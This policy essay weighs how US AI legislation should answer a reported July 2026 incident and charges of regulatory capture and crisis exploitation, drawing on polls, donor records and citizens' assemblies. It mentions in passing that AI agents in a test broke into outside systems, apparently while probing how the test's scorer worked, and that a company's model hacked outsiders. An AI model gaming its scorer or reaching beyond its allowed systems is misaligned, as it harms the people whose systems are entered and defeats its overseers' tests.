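In late July, nobody outside OpenAI knew that its monitors had not covered the tests or that its staff had let the June run continue. Waiting had the clear advantage that sponsors can now use these findings in their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act expands incident reporting. The revision also adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Recursive self-improvement may be a serious danger, but it played no part in the July break-in, so the sponsors should justify these requirements with other evidence.

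Voters have since had a say, unlike the residents of New Orleans before their schools changed hands. In November they gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and many named AI as a reason for their choice. That gives the new Congress a better claim to act than the old one had in July. But voters who were worried about data centres did not thereby endorse a ban on superintelligence, so the election isn't a mandate for every measure drafted beforehand. The president can still veto whatever passes. Bills still pending when the old Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, which gives opponents another chance to read them.

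In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which could also improve the next response. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on what to do. The advocates' playbook for the first 72 hours assigned no one to that job. Whether the caucus can do it will depend on how much the companies must tell its members.

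## Who gains, and the accusations against AI companies and safety groups

A reader can judge fit, prior publicity, scrutiny and reversibility mostly from bills and voting records. Interest is harder to judge because it takes evidence about what people believe, own and stand to gain. By the autumn of 2026, nearly everyone in the American argument over AI rules had accused someone else of a hidden interest. Some conservatives and market analysts said that AI companies were exaggerating the danger to shut out rivals or please investors. Conservatives also complained that rich donors had put AI safety people into government. Critics on the left said that talk of human extinction distracted from harms AI already causes.

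These accusations often treat sincerity, financial gain and undue influence as one question. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard example of why they are different. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of sincere moral conviction, while bootleggers supported the same bans because they made money when their legal competitors closed for the day. AI companies are a harder case because the same chief executive may both sincerely support a measure and profit from it. A non-profit has no shares to sell, but it can gain grants, access and jobs for its people.

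### What the companies stand to gain

The venture capitalist David Sacks has made the accusation against companies most persistently. In October 2025, as President Trump's AI adviser, he said that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute apparently arose from Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, which no other major AI company had publicly backed. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state rules that he said hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that simple rules could include thresholds to protect start-ups.

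Sacks returned to the subject on 13 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to "pace the frontier" and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post with approval. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel, and of wanting a regulatory approval process to replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a product. He also suggested a more ordinary commercial motive. A company whose model caused a serious cyberattack could face huge claims, so after the Hugging Face break-in it was good business to give up some power for reliability.

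Sacks is right that a company needs no law to be careful with its own models, but a company that slows down alone may lose its short lead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so they have an innocent reason to ask for an exemption. A cartel would ask for the same exemption, so a public body should set the terms of any such agreement.

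The short lead also gives the companies a reason to want protection. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety views were "very genuinely held", but that the companies lacked "huge moats" against cheaper competitors just as they were about to seek money from the public. Harrison Rolfes of the financial data company PitchBook makes a similar point in The Tribune's copy of an Associated Press story, which ABC News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). He says the leading companies are shielding themselves from competition by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers, and "using the safety as the reason". This is his interpretation of their motives, and he cites no document to support it.

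In the same story, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, said the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors, not asking for more oversight by the centre. Stosz now works for Transluce, which tests models and could benefit from more demand for testing, but anyone can check his description against what the companies have promised.

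There is less evidence that companies exaggerate particular incidents. OpenAI's account of the July break-in was unflattering to OpenAI, and Anthropic at first played down its own incidents. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that cases of its model hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from the letter. A company can gain from raising alarm about AI in general while reassuring people about its own latest accident.

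The laws a company drafts are the best evidence of what it wants. Anthropic's federal bill leaked while the company was promoting it in Congress. In *AI #191*, thezvi called it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Both provisions would reduce the constraints on Anthropic.

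Amodei replied by listing decisions that had been costly for Anthropic: supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model, declining to sell to companies based in China and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive. They are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about risk, but not that the provision overriding state law would make anyone safer.

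### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote a forecast of an AI takeover, thinks the theories about corporate motives are clearly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), he points out that researchers with nothing to sell have the same fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10 percent or more. Some former employees also gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in 2024.

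Alexander also shows that the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of superintelligence risk in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. An adviser he hired that year suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. So his 2026 proposal to pace the frontier can't have been invented to help a share sale.

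This is strong evidence of sincerity, and others have reached the same conclusion without it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of covering corporate spin to conclude that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi argues that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing these dangers, which a company using them as marketing would not do. This argument is weaker, because a company that wants the public to hear its own version of the danger also has a reason to keep employees quiet.

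Some of Alexander's examples are less independent than he suggests. He says that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, just after explaining that Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023 to raise the alarm. Hinton is better seen as someone who gave up a position in the industry. Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, another of the inventors, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. That might make us suspicious of LeCun, but it also shows that people can run an AI company without warning about extinction.

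Even if Alexander is completely right about sincerity, companies could still profit from the measures they propose. Knowing what Amodei believed in 2013 doesn't help a legislator work out who would profit from a clause his company drafted in 2026, and a survey of researchers' fears doesn't show that they support that clause. Alexander's evidence also doesn't address accusations about donors' influence over government, because a non-profit can be independent of AI companies and still depend on a few rich people. He rejects the theory that companies talk about extinction to distract the public, but the talk could draw attention away from other problems even if nobody intends it to.

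### Donors, fellows and evaluators

The case against the non-profits mostly rests on reporting from 2023. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI the same year it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND confirmed that its staff had worked on the order and said that think tanks exist to share research with policymakers.

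Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. One grant went to Rethink Priorities, which funded the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Matsakis thought the new groups shared an ideology and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. But they did not all have the same donor. The co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself, and the AI Policy Institute took money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the AI Policy Institute both had someone ready to comment publicly on the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

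Critics sometimes give much larger totals. In Techdirt's *2024*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt puts the movement's money at $1.6 billion. Nearly all of it comes from a cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, converted into $665 million, and from about $780 million in Open Philanthropy funding. The Open Philanthropy money includes grants against global catastrophes in general, not only AI. Her figure roughly measures what these groups could spend on many things, and it greatly overstates what they have spent on influencing AI law.

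| Who spent or received it | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | over $330 million | Preventing harm from future AI, to October 2023 | Matsakis |
| Horizon Institute | $10.9 million | Its two largest grants received in 2024 | Grantable |
| Technology companies | over $100 million | Political committees for the 2026 elections, as of autumn 2025 | tportal |
| Meta | $65 million | Political spending planned for 2026 | Platformer |
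| Anthropic | $910,000 | Lobbying, April to June 2025 | tportal |

We can't total each side's spending from this table, because the periods differ, the Meta figure may overlap with the one for technology companies, and much of Open Philanthropy's money paid for technical research. The corporate figures come from Platformer, a technology newsletter, and tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, a Croatian article that relays American reporting. They do show that companies, as well as the donors behind AI safety, are spending money to gain influence. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political committees to fight state AI rules.

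Horizon is the best case to examine because both sides agree on what it does. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for potential donors, reports that every fellow who has finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. Donors see that as a success, but Politico's readers may see it as the problem. Unlike lobbyists, who must register and who visit from outside, fellows work inside the office, and few voters will know who is paying them.

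Disclosure of Horizon's donors in tax filings is poor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on those filings, lists the largest grant to Horizon in 2024 as $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, with the purpose given as "HEALTH". The next was $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, in which people deposit money and recommend grants later. The filing names the fund manager but not the person whose money it was, though Horizon may well publish its donors elsewhere.

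The Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group that opposes content moderation, has turned these connections into a broader theory. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups interpret alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. Much of the report's evidence is about associations. The group objects that the head of METR has supported open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets over half its money from the federal government. Neither fact bears on whether METR described the July break-in correctly. The report's other main example is Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to an OpenAI programme on public participation, who in 2021 had suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts without banning him. That may be a reason to distrust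 his judgement on free speech, but it isn't evidence that anyone placed a text in government. Politico's reporting on RAND is much better evidence of that.

The foundation's point about investors is stronger. Sacks made a similar point when he said that METR was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, are two of the biggest donors to AI safety groups, and both invested in Anthropic in 2021. This doesn't prove that either has influenced an evaluation. But when a company proposes a particular evaluator for its models, and perhaps for its competitors', the public should know about any funding or staff the two share.

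The overlap may soon grow. In *The Flood*, written in July 2026, Leicht expected many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies sold shares to the public, and some to spend the money on AI safety politics. He thinks this could help Congress to act. But only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to receive the money, and he warns of a backlash if it is distributed too narrowly. A non-profit that asks for rules on AI companies could then depend on donors whose wealth is in one company's shares. Those donors might want strict rules out of conscience, but they would still gain if the rules hurt that company's rivals.

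Critics sometimes go further and accuse the non-profits of wanting power for themselves. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most of them are sincere and distinguishes the ideological activists from companies such as Anthropic, but says both want to be in charge. This accusation fits embedded evaluators better than it fits a ban. If nobody may build superintelligence, the ban's supporters wouldn't control it, although someone would still have to decide what counts as superintelligence.

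### Extinction and present harms

The left's accusation is about which dangers get attention. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the public was again discussing existential risk while other serious dangers got lower priority. She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The AP story paraphrases her as saying that the subjects that suit the companies less include surveillance, the environmental impact of data centres and hacking incidents that nobody controls.

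AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decisions, makes a similar argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril compares AI executives, who he says shift attention to possible future catastrophes, with tobacco executives, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an open letter's warning about extinction and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months afterwards, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

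The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one thing led to the other. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy in secret, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked. He also overstates the companies' role. He attributes the letter that von der Leyen repeated to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised it. The Future of Life Institute had organised an earlier letter calling for a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt, who thinks fear of AI has led to too much regulation, blames that institute for getting general-purpose models covered by the AI Act. If she is right, the warnings added duties for the companies they were supposed to benefit.

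Showing that one subject had displaced another would require comparing hearings, budgets or laws over time. Events in 2026 suggest that two subjects can also reinforce each other. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August politicians were talking mostly about data centres. She says public anger about those then merged with alarm over the Hugging Face break-in, and many people on the left who had dismissed AI risk as marketing changed their minds. Her account is only an impression, formed from close up and covering a few weeks.

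Shoker's complaint still matters when legislators choose a remedy. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers sceptical of doomsday forecasts, finds little evidence that the July agents acted of their own will, but accepts that the software can do terrible damage anyway. On that view, a standard for running dangerous tests would be justified even if extinction were impossible. Defending the standard only by talking about extinction makes it easier for opponents to dismiss, and gives readers a reason to ask what happened to the people whose systems the agents entered.

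### Kokotajlo's complaint

Kokotajlo, a former insider who now runs an AI safety group, thinks the companies' warnings do too little and are weakening regulation. He told the Associated Press that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up, which someone should have used to do something good. Sacks, by contrast, thinks the companies' statements are a bid for more regulation.

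The companies' proposals can help us decide between Sacks's account and Kokotajlo's. If Sacks is right, the companies should be asking for heavy rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If Kokotajlo is right, they should prefer promises and light rules that make stronger ones seem unnecessary. The voluntary White House accord and audits on terms the companies choose both fit Kokotajlo's account. So does Anthropic's draft bill, at least in its clauses on state law and on blocking models. Lehane's call for mandatory national rules fits it less well. We can't tell from these proposals what the companies intended. Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, thinks Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried and that this makes things worse, because a careful company that keeps building AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

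### The "Screen New Deal"

Companies that want fewer rules also have interests, and Klein made nearly the same accusation against some of them as in her original charge. In May 2020, she argued in The Intercept's *Screen New Deal* that technology companies were using COVID-19 to win public money and looser privacy and safety protections for plans they already had. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, had just asked Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to lead a commission on the state's future after the pandemic. Schmidt named remote learning, telehealth and broadband as its first priorities.

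Klein has unusually good evidence that the agenda was ready beforehand. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress. In slides from May 2019, which a privacy group later obtained through a freedom of information request, the commission warned that China was pulling ahead in AI for medical diagnosis, digital payments and "smart cities". In February 2020, two weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Schmidt wrote in the *New York Times* that the government should double its funding for AI research and then double it again. He gave competition with China as the reason and did not mention health. By April he was recommending much of the same programme as a response to the virus. Klein reports that he still held more than $5.3 billion in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

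The interest test requires evidence like these dates and shareholdings. Schmidt's programme also fit the crisis only in part. Broadband and telehealth helped people who couldn't leave home, but doubling AI research budgets or putting driverless cars on the road would have done little for a pupil whose school had closed. Klein's claim about public resistance is better supported here than it was for Thatcher, because opposition had recently stopped Amazon's planned New York headquarters and hampered an Alphabet project to rebuild part of Toronto's waterfront.

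Her forecast held up less well. She warned that the result would be mass teacher layoffs and hospital closures, but American schools returned to in-person teaching once the emergency eased. She also proposed in the article twice as many teachers and a nurse in every school, which had long been popular causes on the left. She asked for a public debate about both her proposals and Schmidt's, and he could have had no principled objection to that.

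### China as a reason to loosen rules

Schmidt's commission also argued that rules protecting patients were helping China to win, and this argument has outlasted the pandemic. In a 2019 slide, the commission complained that Chinese companies could clear regulatory barriers quickly while American projects were "mired" in health privacy law and FDA approval.

President Trump used the same reasoning in a December 2025 executive order. He argued that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a broader measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, from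 a budget bill. Competition with China had been part of that debate too, so senators already knew about the race he cited.

The order also fit its justification poorly. It singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on discrimination by algorithms, which it said might force AI models to produce false results. Valid or not, that complaint has little to do with China. The claim that safety rules would lose the race is also hard to support with numbers. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. These are one advocate's figures, but they suggest that the administration needed to show how much each state law would slow AI development.

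Sacks had pressed for federal limits on state AI laws, and the order gave his office a role in carrying it out. By the autumn of 2025 he was also facing questions about conflicts of interest. According to tportal, he and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold most of their stakes in AI and cryptocurrency projects. But in July 2025 Craft had taken part in a $22 million investment in Vultron, which builds AI tools for government contractors, and the announcement mentioned that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130 days a year that his kind of government appointment allowed. He may sincerely believe that state rules hurt start-ups, as Amodei believes that AI is dangerous, but readers should expect the same disclosure from both.

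## How to prepare AI measures that can answer the charge

A group preparing AI measures for the next incident can answer much of Klein's charge in advance, mostly by giving up advantages that a less scrupulous group would keep. It has five things to do before the incident and two more after it.

### Before an incident

The group should start by publishing the full text of its measure and inviting opponents to attack it. A summary can too easily leave out the clauses people fight over, which settle who holds a power and what evidence they need to use it. The group should also publish the objections it receives and a record of what it changed. Critics could then no longer say that the group hid its agenda, though they could still say it was prepared beforehand. Publishing the objections before a crisis also makes it harder to claim that shock left people unable to resist.

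Publishing early gives companies months to organise against a bill or to draft a milder one. It also weakens the group's bargaining position by showing everyone how far it wanted to go. Early publication may also achieve nothing, because a busy lobbyist has little reason to criticise a bill that no legislator has taken up. A group could instead pay a hostile expert to write the critique, much as software companies pay people to attack their products. The worst failure is to publish one text and promote another. Anthropic had published its principles in June 2026, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company did not confirm it was circulating a bill until 16 October, the day Politico revealed the draft.

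Next, the group should write down its trigger, the kind of event that would lead it to ask for the measure. The measure itself should state what would let officials use any new power. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends conditional rules of this kind, which it calls if-then commitments. A trigger is a good answer to Klein's claim about shock, because people who set the condition during a calm period don't have to decide while frightened whether an event is bad enough.

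The drawback of a trigger is that it also binds the people who wrote it. If an incident falls just short, they have to say so and wait. Numerical thresholds can also become outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later it emerged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading reasoning model. That figure leaves out earlier research, so the two amounts aren't quite comparable, but legislators would probably have had to change the threshold soon. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which solves the problem by giving the agency more discretion. A trigger restrains nobody if its wording fits any event, or if the group that wants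 the measure also decides whether an event meets the condition.

The group should then tie each measure to the kind of incident it would address, and split up any bill that covers several kinds. For example, accidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face could justify a duty to monitor internal tests, but not a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which addresses biological threats. Matching measures to incidents is the best available answer to Klein's claim that such policies harm most people and enrich a few. Nobody can know a measure's results when the legislature votes, but one that would have interrupted the disaster at least has a public benefit to weigh against whatever its promoters gain.

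Splitting a bill loses votes, because large packages pass by giving every faction something it wants. A group may also discover that no likely incident would support the measure it cares about most, and then be tempted to describe incidents so broadly that any of them would seem to support it. Drafters can guard against this by writing down, for each measure, a serious incident that would *not* justify it. If they can't think of one, they haven't tied the measure to any particular kind of incident.

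Disclosure also bears on the claim that a few people gain, and it belongs on the same page as the bill. It should cover who wrote the text, who the large donors are (including the person behind a donor-advised fund), which of them hold shares in AI companies, and whether the group pays anyone who works in government. A group should also disclose any work it may gain if its measure passes. For example, Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise independent evaluators such as METR, so an evaluator that supports the idea should mention that it could receive the money. Critics will use the list, though, and some will treat every connection as proof of corruption, as the Foundation for Freedom Online did with METR. Some donors will leave rather than appear on it. Accurate disclosure can also be uninformative, like the tax filing that gave the purpose of a $7.5 million grant to an AI fellowship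 programme as "HEALTH".

Finally, the group should write expiry and review into the text. A power to stop a company or a model should lapse unless legislators renew it. A duty that protects a scattered public from an organised industry should have a dated review instead, for the reasons Coffee gave. Klein says that shock wears off, so a later vote lets people decide again once it has. The review also produces evidence about harm that was missing when the measure passed. But the sponsors then have to win the argument twice. Legislatures renew most expiring powers, and people knew little about how officials were using section 215 of the PATRIOT Act when it came up for renewal. The measure should therefore also list what officials must publish, such as how many reports they received, how many orders they sought and how many a judge refused.

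### After an incident

After an incident, the group should correct exaggerated accounts, including those that help its case, because Klein's claim about shock depends partly on frightened people believing something false. For example, when METR reported that the agents in the July break-in had mainly been trying to learn how a test's scorer worked, supporters of stricter rules could have pointed this out immediately. The group should be equally careful with predictions. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports Dario Amodei's warning that AI agents acting together could seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps within six months. Supporters may quote this as his forecast, but the break-in didn't demonstrate it.

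Allies will complain that such corrections help the other side. They may be right in the short run, because fewer people read a correction than the story it corrects. The group will probably benefit later, when it says another incident is serious and its record makes the claim believable. But a group that corrects only small errors, or waits until after the vote, will not earn that record.

Klein objected to people using a crisis for a purpose that had little to do with it, and the plainest answer is to leave unrelated incidents alone. At the end of October 2026, for example, a scandal broke over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American officials had investigated for suspected smuggling of restricted AI chips. Lau and colleagues report that the affair gave momentum to a push in Congress to add chip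 export rules to the annual defence bill. A rule to verify where exported chips end up would address the suspected smuggling. A permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which one of the bills contains, goes well beyond it, although smuggling does weaken any existing limit. A group that has wanted the ban for years should argue for it on other grounds.

The group gives up a lot by staying quiet if policy windows are as rare as Kingdon's followers think, and its rivals may not show the same restraint. Deciding when to stay quiet also requires judgement, since few incidents are wholly unrelated to a general danger. The group will judge better if it has already written down which incidents are relevant to which measures, because it will be most tempted to see a connection just after an incident happens.

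### "The public already wants this"

Supporters of AI rules can reply that Klein's charge depends on a policy the public would otherwise resist. Polls have shown for years that most Americans want AI regulation. Pew, an independent research centre, and the polling company Gallup asked about this well before the break-in, as did the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
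|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 (published April 2025) | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% as fast as possible without regulation |

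Fear in July 2026 did not create the public's wish for AI rules, because four in five adults had already expressed it the year before. Demand was still high in October 2026, when 66 percent of registered voters in a survey cited by the National Law Review wanted more AI regulation. This is better evidence of public support than the reformers of the New Orleans schools had, and it seriously weakens Klein's claim about public resistance as an objection to AI rules in general.

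The wording limits what else the polls can support. Gallup's question is the strongest of the three because it mentions a trade-off. But Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded, and asked about keeping rules rather than adding any. The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would vote differently on most bills.

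People also agree less when the question becomes specific. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that there is little consensus on how to do it or whom to trust with it. If the 66 percent who wanted more regulation in October were divided evenly among those who wanted companies to pay for harm, those who wanted licences and those who wanted a ban, each proposal would have the support of 22 percent of voters, and its sponsor could still say that two thirds of the public wanted action. The real division is surely less neat, and many people would accept more than one of these proposals, but a legislator can't learn from the headline figure which ones they would accept.

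### What the November exit polls measured

After the elections of November 2026, supporters of AI rules could cite votes as well as opinions. Relying on an NBC exit poll, Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, but that its shape was unclear. Crowell & Moring describe what is evidently the same poll result as 56 percent of voters calling "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23 percent called data centres crucial and 33 percent called them a major factor. Those figures also add up to 56 percent, but this description doesn't mention AI.

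The difference matters because a voter can oppose a data centre without having heard of Hugging Face. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of electricity or water. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centre construction, but those measures dealt with buildings and power, not with how a company tests its models.

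CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found a somewhat closer connection. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data centre in their community. But data centres were not the most important issue in the CBS poll either, and Nazzaro and Frazin put the economy, corruption and the state of democracy ahead of them. An honest sponsor could say that the election showed broad unease about AI and gave the new Congress good reason to hold hearings. Claiming that voters approved a reporting deadline or a power to halt models would repeat Klein's mistake about Obama's 2008 victory.

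So a poll or election of this kind can't show consent to a specific bill unless people knew its terms and what they would give up for it. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) argues more generally that polling can do only so much to settle what sort of regulation people want and from whom. In a representative government, legislators can consent on the public's behalf, but then the sponsor has to show that they examined the bill and can't offer a poll instead.

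### Asking people who have had time to think

A citizens' assembly deals with part of this problem by giving ordinary people time and information before asking for their views. In a Deliberative Poll, a related method, participants answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questions again.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation from October 2025 that comes close to what a sponsor needs. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in an actual statute, Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The organisers compared their answers with those of control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from that of changes in the news. The samples are small. Even if the 52 Coloradans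 were a perfect random sample, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Another limitation is that the statute covers predictive algorithms, not the generative models that power agents like those in the July incident.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, accompanied by a survey of 734 people. The organisers chose the members at random to reflect the region's diversity, and the members produced 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's summary of the results, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, gives the proposals' main themes as privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Meaningful human control would support many AI safety measures in principle, but it is so broad that a company and its fiercest critic could both endorse it.

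Other exercises show how much depends on who takes part. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations in November 2026, with AI as one topic among many, from media literacy to social cohesion. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day event that the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls a stakeholder assembly. The event's report recommended holding a citizens' assembly on AI. Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI) reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025, in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Their involvement may make the companies more likely to listen, but it also gives them a chance to influence which questions people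 discuss.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes something much larger, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone must cooperate to catch a stag, but each hunter is tempted to leave for a hare. Companies and governments would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, and an assembly that all of them found credible could help create that trust. The assembly would have far more input legitimacy than a draft treaty from a think tank. But it could not enforce its decisions, so it would still need the governments that fear losing the race to accept them.

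A group preparing one national bill could take the more modest step of paying an independent university team to run a Deliberative Poll on the full text. Opponents would help write the briefing, and the group would promise beforehand to publish the results, whatever they were. This would cost more than an ordinary survey and might embarrass the sponsors. But if participants still supported the bill after hearing the best case against it, the sponsors would have much better evidence of consent than any poll in the table provides.

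### Building capacity now and choosing rules later

Winter and Bullock offer a way to avoid much of the problem. In an April 2026 essay, they argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their argument assumes that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows how, that its military uses mean it will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the necessary institutions takes years.

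They would have companies report sensitive information to government and publish the rest, and have auditors check it later. They also want protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better defences against theft, and much more hiring, including a "reserve corps" of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. They say these measures would barely burden companies. A Biden-era proposal for federal reporting would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

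The strategy helps answer Klein because it mostly lacks the agenda she objects to. A government that has hired good engineers hasn't yet decided who will win or lose from the rules. Winter and Bullock also leave out wider emergency powers because they worry that governments would abuse them. They cite the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract.

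But if the choice of rules is left for later, it could end up being made during the crisis. Suppose a well-staffed agency finds in 2028 that a model is dangerous, and Congress has never debated how to respond. Officials will know more than the Treasury did in September 2008, but they will still be writing rules in a hurry, with few people in a position to object. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic legitimacy are often in tension. They rely on elected branches to oversee agencies, and argue that better preparation would give society more time to choose. That is plausible, but debating the rules beforehand, as in Scarry's approach, would leave less to chance. A group can combine the two approaches by building capacity and publishing draft rules at the same time.

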